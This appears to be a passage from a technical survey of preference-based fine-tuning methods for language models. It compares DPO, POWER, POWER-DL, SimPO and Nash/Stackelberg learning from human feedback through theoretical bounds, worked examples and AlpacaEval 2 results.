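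This also addresses a weakness of DPO. In the earlier example, DPO's loss was the same whether the policy gave A and B log-probabilities of −37 and −45 or of −45 and −53. With $\eta\beta=0.01$, the supervised term adds 0.37 to the loss in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so training now favours the first policy, which gives A a higher probability.

Removing the opponent also removes the risk of cycling, but the swap requires the set of reward functions to be compact and the objective to behave like a convex function on it. Linear rewards with bounded weights meet these conditions. In the derivation, the policy can also be any distribution, but the rewards that a neural policy can express through its log-probabilities need not form a convex set. Minimising this loss over a network's weights therefore may not solve the original game.

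### Coverage and rare mistakes

Rashidinejad and Tian replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that counts each response in inverse proportion to its length. According to their account, the bound of Liu and colleagues worsens as the policy used for comparison moves away from the reference policy, and it can become infinite. The entropy bonus avoids this. The resulting method, POWER, has the loss

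$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l)}{|y_l|}+\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens and the prompt is left out for brevity.

With $N$ preference pairs and rewards between 0 and $R$, the exact solution of the POWER game is worse than any comparison policy $\pi$ by at most about

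$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big[(C^2+1)\,(1+e^R)^2\,\iota+H_w(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward functions, and $H_w(\pi)$ is the comparison policy's weighted entropy. The set must contain the true reward, but the rewards need not be linear.

$C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. It is the largest possible value, over reward functions, of the error in comparing that policy's responses with the baseline's, divided by the root-mean-square error on the data. Suppose the comparison policy always answers B, the baseline always answers A, and 1% of the data compare the two. If a reward function is wrong only about this pair, its error in comparing the policies is ten times its root-mean-square error on the data, so $C=10$. If all the data compared A with B, $C$ would be 1.

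If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. Ignoring constants, $\iota$ and the entropy term, this takes about 800 pairs when $C=1$ and about two million when $C=10$. The smaller dataset in the experiments had about 7,000 pairs. If the data don't cover a response that the comparison policy relies on, $C$ can be infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

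POWER's guarantee therefore covers a shift towards new prompts or responses as long as the data include enough similar ones. It doesn't cover users with different preferences, because performance is measured by the same reward that produced the labels.

Rashidinejad and Tian use small examples to show how one unlucky label can lead other methods to a poor policy. In one example, a good answer has reward 1, a bad answer has reward 0, and the data compare them only about once. With a probability of at least 10%, the data contain exactly one comparison of the two, and its label favours the bad answer. DPO then makes the bad answer as likely as it can, and the average reward falls more than 0.15 short of the best policy's. A larger dataset does not help, because the example makes this comparison proportionally rarer as the dataset grows. POWER finds the best policy in this case if $\eta$ is large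 enough.

In the reverse case, the reference policy already favours a good answer, but that answer loses the only comparison it appears in. POWER and DPO with the supervised term both make the policy worse by more than 0.2. This is consistent with the theorem, because $C^2$ grows in proportion to $N$ as the good answer's comparisons become rarer, so the bound gets looser with more data.

To fix this second failure, Rashidinejad and Tian let each label drift during training towards the value at which its gradient is zero. Rarely compared pairs then barely change the policy, while frequently compared pairs still change it. They prove this for a single pair in isolation, but not for the full method, POWER-DL, which combines the drifting labels with POWER.

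The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B. "Base" policies were trained on existing preference data after basic fine-tuning, and "Instruct" policies on their own responses, which a reward model ranked.

| Method | HelpSteer2, Base | HelpSteer2, Instruct | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.52% | 40.87% | 22.53% | 44.20% |
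| DPO with supervised term | 18.33% | 39.85% | 19.11% | 45.98% |
| SimPO | 25.35% | 43.23% | 24.38% | 43.24% |
| POWER | 29.57% | 43.52% | 23.72% | 46.93% |
| POWER-DL | 31.52% | 47.16% | 27.00% | 48.97% |

Having a guarantee did not reliably improve results. DPO with the supervised term did worse than plain DPO in three of the four settings. POWER beat DPO in all four, but SimPO, which like POWER divides log-probabilities by length but has no guarantee, beat DPO in three. Length normalisation may therefore account for part of POWER's advantage. POWER-DL, the version without a complete proof, had the best results.

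### Policies that play each other

All of these reward functions require preferences to be consistent, but a population's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose 40% of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this, because C would have to score both below and above A.

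Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, a game in which each of two policies maximises the probability that its answer is preferred to the other's. With a KL penalty on each policy, the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. In the example without penalties, the equilibrium policy answers A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

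In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a Leader policy answers first, and a Follower policy sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Here the Leader always answers A, which at least 40% of users prefer to any single alternative, and the Follower replies with C. A user who dislikes the Leader's answer can therefore ask for the Follower's.

This game has the same structure as that of Formenti and colleagues, with preference in place of disagreement, and positive penalties again make the equilibrium unique. The original paper proved convergence only for the average iterate and left last-iterate convergence open. Formenti and colleagues' theorem settles that question for SMIDA when the set of responses is small enough to store. Other researchers have proved last-iterate convergence for some Nash learning algorithms, including one based on extragradient steps.

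None of these proofs extends to the networks' weights. The practical Stackelberg algorithm departs further from the theory by using one network for both roles, with different prompts, so every update to the Follower also changes the Leader. The Follower's answers still beat the Leader's in 60.5% of comparisons, but the judge was the same preference model that guided training. In a larger experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, the Follower's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.6%, against the Leader's 35.0%. The Leader did better on a test of following precise instructions, scoring 71.7% to the Follower's 61.9%.

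Allowing for cycles also makes preferences harder to estimate. A reward model can combine all the comparisons that involve a response, whereas an unrestricted preference model has to learn each pair separately. In an example from Formenti and colleagues where a reward function exists, the preference model's error bound for 100 responses is about six times the reward model's, at 95% confidence and with the same labels.

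The equilibrium guarantees cover changes in the opposing policy but do not extend to changes in the user population. If the three groups' shares shift from 40%, 30% and 30% to 20%, 40% and 40%, the Leader's answer A beats its strongest rival only 20% of the time, down from 40%. The Nash policy computed for the original shares no longer guarantees a 50% win rate, because an opponent that always answers C now beats it 60% of the time.
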